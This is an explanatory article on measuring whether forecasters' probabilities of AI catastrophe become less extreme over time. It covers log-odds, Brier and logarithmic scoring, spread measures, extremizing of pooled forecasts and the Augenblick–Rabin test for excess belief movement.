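# Do forecasters' probabilities on AI risk become less extreme over time, and how can that be measured?

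## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population. Forecasters' estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 participants, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical of it. By the end, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups answered the same question, which counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", defined as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years.

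Public statements vary even more. The highest figure in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. At the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

People informally call such a number p(doom). It often comes without a definition of doom or a deadline, and when it has them, they tend to get lost when others repeat the number. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the same 25% as his chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in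 September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade", but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the deadline as 2030. Anyone who later compares these restated forecasts with newer ones may see changes of mind that never happened.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers mostly give their probabilities in surveys. The largest survey cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reached thousands of authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Field's own survey of 111 experts found two clusters of belief. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers, who study how to prevent catastrophic outcomes, belong mostly to the second.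 Survey results therefore depend a good deal on which experts respond. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, while industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, usually on politics and economics. Company leaders such as Amodei and Elon Musk give their probabilities in interviews. Traders on prediction markets produce a probability indirectly, through the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens.

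The newest forecasters are AI models. On September 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four of them for the probability of a catastrophe, with AI as the proximate cause, that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Their median was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A panel of human experts, answering a similar question a few months earlier, had given 0.3% and 2%. On ordinary questions, several AI systems had statistically matched superforecasters by July 2026 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test using real events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how far that skill carries over to less traditional kinds of question.

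### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability for a one-off event, such as an AI catastrophe this century, expresses how likely a person thinks the event is, because the century can't be repeated to count how often it happens. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) illustrates this with coins. The probability of heads should be 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction. The same probability can therefore reflect different amounts of knowledge, so a reader has to find out separately how much the forecaster knows.

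Differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% are easier to see as odds than as percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p), and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
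| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds from any starting point, whether the move is from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%. On this scale the two groups of 2023 stood at −6.72 and −1.39. Their odds differed by a factor of about 208, though their probabilities were just under 20 percentage points apart, about the same as the gap between 50% and 70%. Log-odds also magnify small differences near 100%. Field gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99%, while Axios gives 99.99%. The difference, which looks like rounding, raises the odds from 99 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, about as large a change in log-odds as going from 1% to 50%.

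### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty events and ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If twenty happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing much. If ten of twenty questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 90% to ten of the questions, nine of which turn out "yes", and 10% to the other ten, one of which turns out "yes". This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are far more useful.

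The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, tells the two apart. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 20% costs 0.04 if the event fails to happen and 0.64 if it happens. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the sharper one scores 0.09. Sanders showed in 1963, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, that the score is a sum of two penalties: one for poor calibration, the other for giving the same probability to events that turn out differently. For a sense of scale, the best AI model on ForecastBench in 2025 scored 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. That amounts to a typical miss of about 32 percentage points. (Some authors add up the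 squared error over every possible answer, as in the formula in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018); this doubles the score of a yes/no forecast.)

Can a forecaster do better by shading the number? Suppose someone believes p and reports x. The expected Brier score is

p(1−x)² + (1−p)x² = p(1−p) + (x−p)².

The last term vanishes only when x equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes its main benefit as enforcing honest and careful forecasts. Even an honest forecaster should expect a penalty of p(1−p). This is largest, at 0.25, for a belief of 50% and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%, so it is a natural measure of how uncertain a person is.

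The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A 20% forecast receives a penalty of 1.609 if the event happens and 0.223 if it does not. The penalties for independent events add up to the penalty for the combined outcome. For example, a forecaster who gives 80% and 50% to two independent events implicitly gives 40% to both happening. If both happen, the penalties are 0.223 and 0.693, which sum to 0.916, the penalty for a 40% forecast.

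The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events differently. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it happens. Both receive a Brier penalty of nearly 1, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. The logarithmic penalty for a forecast of exactly zero would be infinite.

### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose that no existential catastrophe occurs by 2100. In 2023, the sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. The ratio is 1.25, so an observer who had thought each group equally likely to have the right number would then give the sceptics about a 56% chance of having it. The observer's view would change little after 77 years because the concerned group also thought this outcome more likely than not.

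A catastrophe would favour the concerned group over the sceptics by 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to score the forecasts. Repeated trials would solve this problem. If the groups had disagreed in the same way about fourteen independent events and none had happened, the evidence would favour the sceptics by more than 20 to 1. Because there is only one twenty-first century, researchers look at other observable evidence, including how the forecasts change over time.

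### The idea that extreme forecasters soften

Many people expect forecasters who start near 0% or 100% to move toward the middle over time. One reason is that sceptics and pessimists see the same new AI systems, accidents and laws, so their starting assumptions should matter less and less.

Debate should help too. In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that his objections were little more than first thoughts, and that the other side had long had answers to them. After reading those answers he takes the risk more seriously, but says he is "far too uncertain" to press any particular position. We would expect this kind of change if debate helps, though people who write publicly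 about changing their minds are not a random sample.

An embarrassing public miss should also make a forecaster less sure of the next prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts and Todd had underestimated it too. Such a miss need not change a forecaster's p(doom), however, since a person can misjudge how fast AI improves and keep the same view of how dangerous it is.

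The rival expectation is that evidence makes views firmer. Good evidence moves probabilities toward 100% for events that will happen and toward 0% for those that won't. For example, a forecast of rain on Saturday may reasonably rise from 40% on Monday to 95% on Saturday morning.

Forecasters' views can also harden for worse reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while its concerned participants tended to start from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. An uneventful year is consistent with both starting points. Social pressure may also play a part. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that a high p(doom) has come to signal commitment to the cause among people who work on AI safety. If they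 are right, people in the field who lower their estimates risk looking less committed to their peers.

### The objection that p(doom) is a made-up number

Many people deny that these probabilities mean anything. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is not a satisfactory test for forecasts of human extinction. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios). Yudkowsky, whose estimate is near the top of the range, also dislikes the use of p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which one complaint is that a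 useful figure would be conditional on what people do about the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the objection. A forecaster can justify a probability by past frequencies, as car insurers do, or by a trusted model of how the event comes about. Asteroid risk has some of both, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. AI catastrophe has neither, so the only justification left is the forecaster's track record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails too. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably identify the better one. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and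 the same assumptions would give a figure of roughly a hundred thousand. No human forecaster will answer that many either, so an ordinary track record cannot show whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million.

Alexander replies that a ban on numbers would leave people with the same beliefs but vaguer words for them. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and a government might want to respond differently to each. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects strongly to publishing such figures because the public takes them for expert estimates based on data. Gold grants, however, that they can help a person compare and update their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise limit their argument to public policy and do not object to forecasting as research.

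Forecasts that someone repeats over the years can be tested for consistency long before they can be tested for accuracy. Some tests need forecasts from only one date. A person's probability of catastrophe by 2050 should not be lower than their probability by 2030, and their probability of an AI catastrophe should not exceed their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Other tests compare forecasts over time. In May and June 2026, the expert panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gave forecasts that depended on the speed of AI progress by 2030. The median probability that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid, and 5% overall. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario has occurred, and an expert who gave those answers should have moved most of the way to 2% or 10%, unless other important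 evidence has emerged. An expert who still says 5% should explain why. A forecast that falls a little every year in a predictable way also needs explaining, because a forecaster who can foresee next year's revision should make it now. A forecast can pass these tests and still be wrong. Someone who says 0.1% every year, whatever happens, may never contradict an earlier answer but may be ignoring new evidence.

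## Three meanings of "less extreme" and a measure for each

The claim that forecasts of AI catastrophe become less extreme could mean that people's probabilities move toward 50%, toward one another, or toward calibration. A group can do any one of these without the other two. If ten people with very different numbers all end up at 1%, they have come to agree, and most of them have probably moved away from 50%. Whether they are better calibrated depends on what happens.

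### Toward 50%

One measure is the average uncertainty of a group of n people,

U = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ),

where pᵢ is person i's probability. Another is the mean absolute log-odds,

L = (1/n) Σ |ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))|,

which is zero if everyone says 50% and has no upper limit. When everyone moves toward 50%, U rises and L falls. Both need only forecasts of the same event at two dates, and one person's forecasts are enough.

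The two measures can disagree. Suppose a sceptic goes from 0.1% to 1% while a more worried colleague goes from 30% to 20%. The pair looks more extreme by U, which falls from 0.105 to 0.085, but less extreme by L, which falls from 3.88 to 2.99. For small probabilities p(1−p) is almost equal to p, so the sceptic's tenfold increase raises their p(1−p) by only 0.009, while the colleague's ten-point drop lowers theirs by 0.05. In log-odds the sceptic's change is much larger, 2.31 against 0.54.

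Neither measure shows why people changed their forecasts. A rational forecaster should expect p(1−p) to fall on average as evidence arrives, so a rise in U is not necessarily a sign of good reasoning. Comparing forecasts from two dates also misses any changes in between. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by a set date at 25%, then 45%, then 9%. The average revision is 28 points, but the first and last forecasts differ by only 16.

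### Toward one another

Spread is how far a group's forecasts lie from one another at one date. The usual measure is the standard deviation,

s = √[(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²],

where xᵢ is person i's forecast, in percentage points or in log-odds, and x̄ is the group's mean on the same scale. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is less sensitive to a few unusual answers. Both need forecasts from several people at each date. If the people differ between dates, a smaller spread may only mean that a more like-minded group answered.

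Spread does not depend on where the group stands. It is zero if everyone says 1%, and also if everyone says 99%.

A confidence interval around an average forecast measures how precisely a survey estimates that average, but readers can easily mistake it for the spread of the forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers. The middle half of the experts gave anything from 1% to 60% for the chance that AI could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048. Earlier charts from the survey had shown a 95% confidence interval around the average forecast, which is far narrower. That interval shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as ever, so anyone who took it for the spread would see convergence whenever the survey grew.

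### Toward calibration

To test whether forecasts have become more accurate, researchers need questions with known outcomes. If a person gave event i a probability pᵢ at the first date and qᵢ at the second, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the change in Brier score is

ΔB = (1/n) Σ [(qᵢ − oᵢ)² − (pᵢ − oᵢ)²],

where n is now the number of questions. A negative value is an improvement. For the logarithmic score, the logarithmic penalties replace the squared errors. If the questions differ between the dates, they also have to be about equally hard. Atanasov and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each forecaster with others on the same question.

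A better score does not prove better calibration, because scores also reward discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, describe a judge who gives 2% to every true proposition and 1% to every false one, and so has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. To measure calibration alone, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, sort forecasts into ten bins, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This method needs many resolved questions, and they had 965.

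For AI catastrophe, the bigger problem is that the main question has no outcome yet, so forecasters can only be scored on other questions, and those scores may not carry over. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

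### Two pairs of forecasters

Suppose one person moves from 1% to 5% and another from 20% to 40%. Both are now nearer 50%, but the gap between them has grown from 19 to 35 percentage points.

In log-odds, the two forecasts have moved closer together. They start at odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 24.75, and end at 1 to 19 and 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of 12.67. The gap in log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of that factor, falls from 3.21 to 2.54. The gap in percentage points grows from 19 to 35, so it is correct to say that the two disagree more than before on one scale and less on the other.

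If two forecasters start at 20% and 60% and end at 5% and 10%, they agree much more closely on either scale, but both probabilities are more extreme.

| Measure | First pair, before (1%, 20%) | First pair, after (5%, 40%) | Second pair, before (20%, 60%) | Second pair, after (5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean p(1−p) | 0.085 | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.069 |
| Mean absolute log-odds | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 2.57 |
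| Gap in points | 19 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Gap in log-odds | 3.21 | 2.54 | 1.79 | 0.75 |

(With two people, the standard deviation is simply half the gap.)

One event could not show whether the first pair became more accurate, so suppose they had made the same change on many separate questions. Their average Brier score would improve only if more than 25.5% of the events happened. Their average logarithmic score would improve if more than 12.5% happened, because it penalises the original 1% forecasts so heavily when an event occurs. If 20% happened, their logarithmic score would improve but their Brier score would get worse.

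Such reversals occur in practice, though the differences can be tiny. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one AI model to forecast, rewarding each copy by a different scoring rule. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had a Brier score of 0.1653, but its logarithmic score and calibration were better than those of the Brier-trained copy.

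### Which scale suits small probabilities

The average of a set of probabilities hardly changes when a very low forecast falls further. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 3.2% and 1.0%. A similar problem arose when earlier analysts of the AI survey fitted smooth curves to each expert's answers by minimising squared error in probabilities. One expert had given a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, which is only ten points higher but multiplies the odds by 777.

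Log-odds are therefore the better main scale for AI catastrophe, where one camp's median can be 0.12% and another's 20%. But the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% is large in log-odds, and a sceptic may have no real basis for choosing between them. Adamczewski recommends averaging log-odds only if extreme answers should be taken at face value. Percentage points also matter more for some decisions, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. A move from 5% to 40% adds far more expected deaths than one from 0.01% to 1%, though the second is the larger change in log-odds. It makes sense to report both and state the scale each time.

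### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

A single answer of 0% or 100% makes L infinite, because the log-odds of both are infinite. Such answers are common in surveys. In the AI survey, the median probability given for machines being able to take over every occupation within ten years was 0%.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the usual fix is to raise answers below a chosen floor to that floor and lower answers above a matching ceiling to that ceiling. Turtel and colleagues used 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice greatly affects the result. If someone moves from 0% to 1%, the change in log-odds is zero with a floor of 1%, 2.31 with a floor of 0.1%, and 4.62 with a floor of 0.01%. Adamczewski considers the choice too subjective for a headline result. In the survey data, the ordinary average of probabilities roughly matched an average of log-odds that treated every answer below about 10% as 10% and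 every answer above about 90% as 90%. Averaging p(doom) in percentage points therefore implicitly makes a similarly drastic correction.

A sensible procedure is to choose the floor before looking at the results, use the same one at every date, and check whether a different floor reverses the conclusion. The share of people who answer exactly 0% or 100% is also worth tracking, because a fall from 30% to 10%, for example, would be good evidence of softening on its own. Medians and quartiles avoid the problem unless so many people answer 0% or 100% that the median or quartile equals one of those values.

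### Means, medians and tails

When most answers are low and a few are high, the mean can be far above the median. On the occupations question, the mean was 6% and the median zero for ten years, and 12.3% and 2% for twenty years. A handful of people changing their minds can move the mean, while the median can stay the same even if many people change theirs.

Consider five people who give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 90%. A year later the lowest has risen to 1% and the highest has dropped to 30%. The median is still 5% and the quartiles are still 1% and 30%, so the interquartile range hasn't changed. But the mean has fallen from 25.2% to 13.4% and the standard deviation from 34 points to 14. A report that gave only the median and quartiles would not show that the two most extreme people had moved toward the middle. The 10th and 90th percentiles help in a large group, but in a small one it is better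 to publish every answer.

Medians have another weakness when opinion splits into two camps. In Adamczewski's analysis, forecasts of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The median then falls in the larger camp, and can jump to the other when a few people join or leave the sample.

### Distance from 50% or from the group

In everyday speech, an extreme view is one far from other people's. If a group's median probability of AI catastrophe is 5%, a member who gives 40% holds an extreme view in this sense, even though 40% is close to 50%, the point of maximum uncertainty. If that person lowers their forecast to 10%, they move toward the group and away from 50%.

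A past frequency can also serve as the reference point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% forecast because it is further from the 10% that everyone already knew. Measured from 50%, the 40% forecast would be the more cautious one. AI catastrophe has no such frequency, so the practical reference points are 50% and the group's own centre.

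If researchers measure distance from the group's centre, they should keep the centre fixed at its value on the first date. Otherwise a person can become less extreme without changing their mind. Suppose someone says 20% in both years while the group's median rises from 2% to 10%. Their distance from the median falls from 2.51 to 0.81 in log-odds, entirely because of other people's forecasts.

### Why moderate averages can be less accurate

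Moderation has no value in itself. Researchers who combine many people's forecasts often improve the result by pushing it away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Baron and colleagues used the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. If a is 2.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%.

They give two reasons why this can help. First, random errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible forecast is 90%, someone can overshoot it by at most 10 points but undershoot it by as much as 90, so errors pull the mean toward the middle. These errors have little effect on the median. Second, people who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly shade their forecasts toward 50%, which affects the median as well as the mean. If they lack different pieces, the group as a whole has more evidence than any member, so its forecast should be further from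 50% than theirs.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recounts an example from Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell the US president that a raid on Osama bin Laden has a 70% chance of success. The president should be more than 70% confident if the advisers rely on different information, but if they all rely on the same information, he learns no more from ten advisers than from one.

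*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an exactly solvable example with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right pooled forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because then there have been two heads. The average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases.

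Baron and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts for 80 questions about international events, each with two possible answers. For people who rated themselves less expert, the best value of a was 3.08, which cut the Brier score of their mean forecast from 0.196 to 0.139. For the more expert, it was 2.43, and the score fell from 0.187 to 0.148. The medians also needed adjustment, but less. These values were chosen after the outcomes were known, so a forecaster choosing a in advance should expect a smaller gain. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a similar one-parameter method for combining forecasts. On data from more than 1,300 experts and 69 geopolitical events, the method beat several widely used alternatives.

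Moving forecasts away from 50% also helps AI forecasters. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge toward 50%, often giving about 60% when something like 85% would be right. Multiplying the log-odds of their system's averaged forecasts by √3, or about 1.73, improved the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The best multiplier for the superforecasters' medians was almost the same, 1.72, so those medians were also too moderate, though most of the questions had nothing to do with catastrophe.

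Whether we should extremize forecasts of AI catastrophe depends on the starting point that the forecasters share. The 2026 expert panel gave a median probability of 5% that AI will kill more than 10% of people by 2100. Pushing that forecast away from 50% with a multiplier of √3 lowers it to 0.6%. But Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that forecasts should be pushed away from the probability everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence. If that were 1%, the same multiplier would raise the 5% to 15%. Nobody knows the shared starting point, so the correction could go in either direction.

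Extremizing may not be needed. People who forecast AI risk have often read the same books and argued with one another, so their evidence overlaps much more than that of the two experts who saw different coin flips. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the case for extremizing, and can even make it more accurate to pull the average back toward the starting point. Baron and colleagues also found datasets where the best value of a was below 1, meaning that moderation improved accuracy, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

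### A probability and a person's confidence in it

Baron and colleagues treat a 40% forecast as the statement "I think it will not happen, with 60% confidence". Confidence in this sense is distance from 50%, which U and L measure. Neither measures how confident a person is in the 40% itself.

The probability of heads starts at 50% for both a fair coin and the coin with the unknown bias. After ten heads in a row, it is still 50% for the fair coin but 92% for the other. Someone with little confidence in a probability should expect new evidence to move it a lot.

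Two people who both put AI catastrophe at 5% may differ in how confident they are in that number. One has studied the question for years and would be surprised to end up outside 3% to 8%, while the other picked the number this morning and could imagine moving to 0.1% or 50% after a week's reading. If the second person spends a year on the subject and still says 5%, their confidence has grown, but U, L and the spread have stayed the same. Gowers was reporting low confidence when he called himself too uncertain to press any position, and he could have said that at almost any probability.

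Researchers can record confidence by asking for a range along with the number. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in a ransomware scenario and gave an interval around each estimate. The researchers checked whether each expert's intervals were wider where the expert was further from the group's view, as we might expect if the expert took disagreement seriously. Some experts fitted this pattern, while others may have been consistently over- or underconfident. The Brier and logarithmic scores for a yes/no event use only the probability, so they don't reward a forecaster for reporting an honest range. Baron and colleagues suggest instead asking people how likely they would be to be right if they had all the available information. They expect the answers to be noisier, since people would have to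 guess how much information they lack.

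## What rational updating predicts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and expects an important piece of evidence within a year. Bad news would raise the forecast to 40% and good news would lower it to 5%. The forecaster must then think that bad news has a chance of 1/7, because

1/7 × 40% + 6/7 × 5% = 10%.

Someone who thought good and bad news equally likely should already be at 22.5%.

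This is the martingale property: a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals the present one. "Rational" here means Bayesian. A Bayesian's probabilities are consistent with one another, and change by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. If pₜ is the probability at date t, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at t] = pₜ.

The property restricts the average revision, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. The forecaster at 10% should consider a fall six times as likely as a rise, but the rise would be six times as large. If 700 people made forecasts like this about 700 unrelated events, about 600 would go down to 5% and about 100 would go up to 40%. The median would fall from 10% to 5% and the mean would stay at 10%, without anyone making a mistake.

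### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this property that works even if nobody ever learns the outcome. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, with the fall in uncertainty, p(1−p). For a single revision from p to q, a little algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

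The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side is zero on average, because the forecaster already knows 2p − 1 at the first date and p − q is zero on average. Adding up successive revisions shows that, over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The forecaster at 10% starts with an uncertainty of 0.090.

| Evidence | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards | Fall in uncertainty |
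|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (rise to 40%) | 1/7 | 0.0900 | 0.2400 | −0.1500 |
| Good (fall to 5%) | 6/7 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0425 |
| Average | | 0.0150 | 0.0750 | 0.0150 |

Movement does not equal the reduction in uncertainty in either row alone. Bad news moves the forecast a lot and leaves the forecaster less certain than before, while good news moves it very little and makes the forecaster much more certain.

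Once the event resolves, no uncertainty remains, so expected total movement is p(1−p), where p is the starting forecast. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and total movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, or 0.25 × 0.75.

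Movement can't be negative, so rational forecasters should never expect uncertainty to rise. Nor should they expect the other measure of extremity, the absolute log-odds, to fall. In the 10% example, it starts at 2.20 and averages 2.58 after the evidence. Rational forecasts therefore become more extreme on average by both measures.

A general drift toward 50% therefore needs an explanation. The evidence may have been surprising, as it is one time in seven in the example. People may have noticed that their earlier numbers were badly thought out. They may also have overreacted to the news, or their earlier numbers may have been partly random. Only the first explanation is consistent with rational updating throughout.

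### Testing a set of forecasts

To run the test on n revisions, researchers calculate the average movement m̄ and the average fall in uncertainty r̄. The excess movement is

X = m̄ − r̄,

and the normalised version is m̄/r̄, which should be close to 1. A value of 1.2 means that forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The test statistic is

Z = √n · X / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the n individual differences between movement and the fall in uncertainty. In a large sample of independent revisions by rational forecasters, Z lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

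Even thousands of revisions can be too small a sample for this test. For example, suppose a politician will win unless they commit a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day raises the forecast of victory a little. If no gaffe comes, the record contains only tiny revisions, and their total movement is less than the fall in uncertainty. The test would then reject a rational forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin ran simulations to see when this problem becomes rare, and suggest using the test only if total movement across the data is at least 3.

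Noise biases the result upward. If a person's stated number differs from their real belief by a random error with variance σ², the expected excess movement is 2σ² per revision instead of zero. An error with a standard deviation of five percentage points adds 0.005, a third of the movement in the 10% example, so the normalised figure for a rational but careless forecaster would be about 1.33. People who answer "about 10%" without much thought could easily make errors this large.

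One forecaster's history is rarely enough to show irrationality. According to Augenblick and Rabin, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. A swing from 10% to 90% adds 0.64, so a forecaster would have to swing between those numbers three times to exceed 1.64. A rational forecaster's total movement can also be arbitrarily small, as the politician's quiet days show.

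The test works better on large groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Normalised excess movement was 1.20, and the excess was more than four standard errors above zero. Random misreporting could explain it only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

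Excess movement is a drift toward 50%, because (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the earlier forecast and q the later one, is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. These forecasters were therefore moving toward 50% more than they should have, and a similar drift in forecasts of AI catastrophe would be a familiar error.

Overreaction can produce this drift even if the person doesn't prefer moderate numbers. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, someone at 20% receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. A Bayesian moves to 50% if the signal favours the event and to about 6% if it doesn't, which averages out at 20%. A person who treats the signal as twice as strong in log-odds moves to 80% or about 1.5%. The average is then 26.6%, because there is much more room to overshoot upward than downward. Forgetting part of what one already knew has a similar effect, while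 confirmation bias and underreaction usually have the opposite effect.

### Many people forecasting one event

In the 10% example, each person's expected movement is 0.015, so the expected total for 200 people is 3. But if all 200 are forecasting the same AI catastrophe, they see the same evidence and move together. There is a one in seven chance that they all go to 40%, for a total movement of 18, and a six in seven chance that they all go to 5%, for a total of 0.5. Excess movement is 0.24 per person in the first case and −0.04 in the second. Because everyone moves by the same amount, s is close to zero and Z is very large in magnitude either way, so the test would be certain to reject even if all 200 people were rational.

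Augenblick and Rabin had forecasts of 291 events, and they clustered their standard errors by person and by event because shared information can move forecasts of the same event together. Clustering can't solve this problem in a survey about one event, however many people respond, so a convincing test of AI-risk forecasters needs forecasts on many separate questions.

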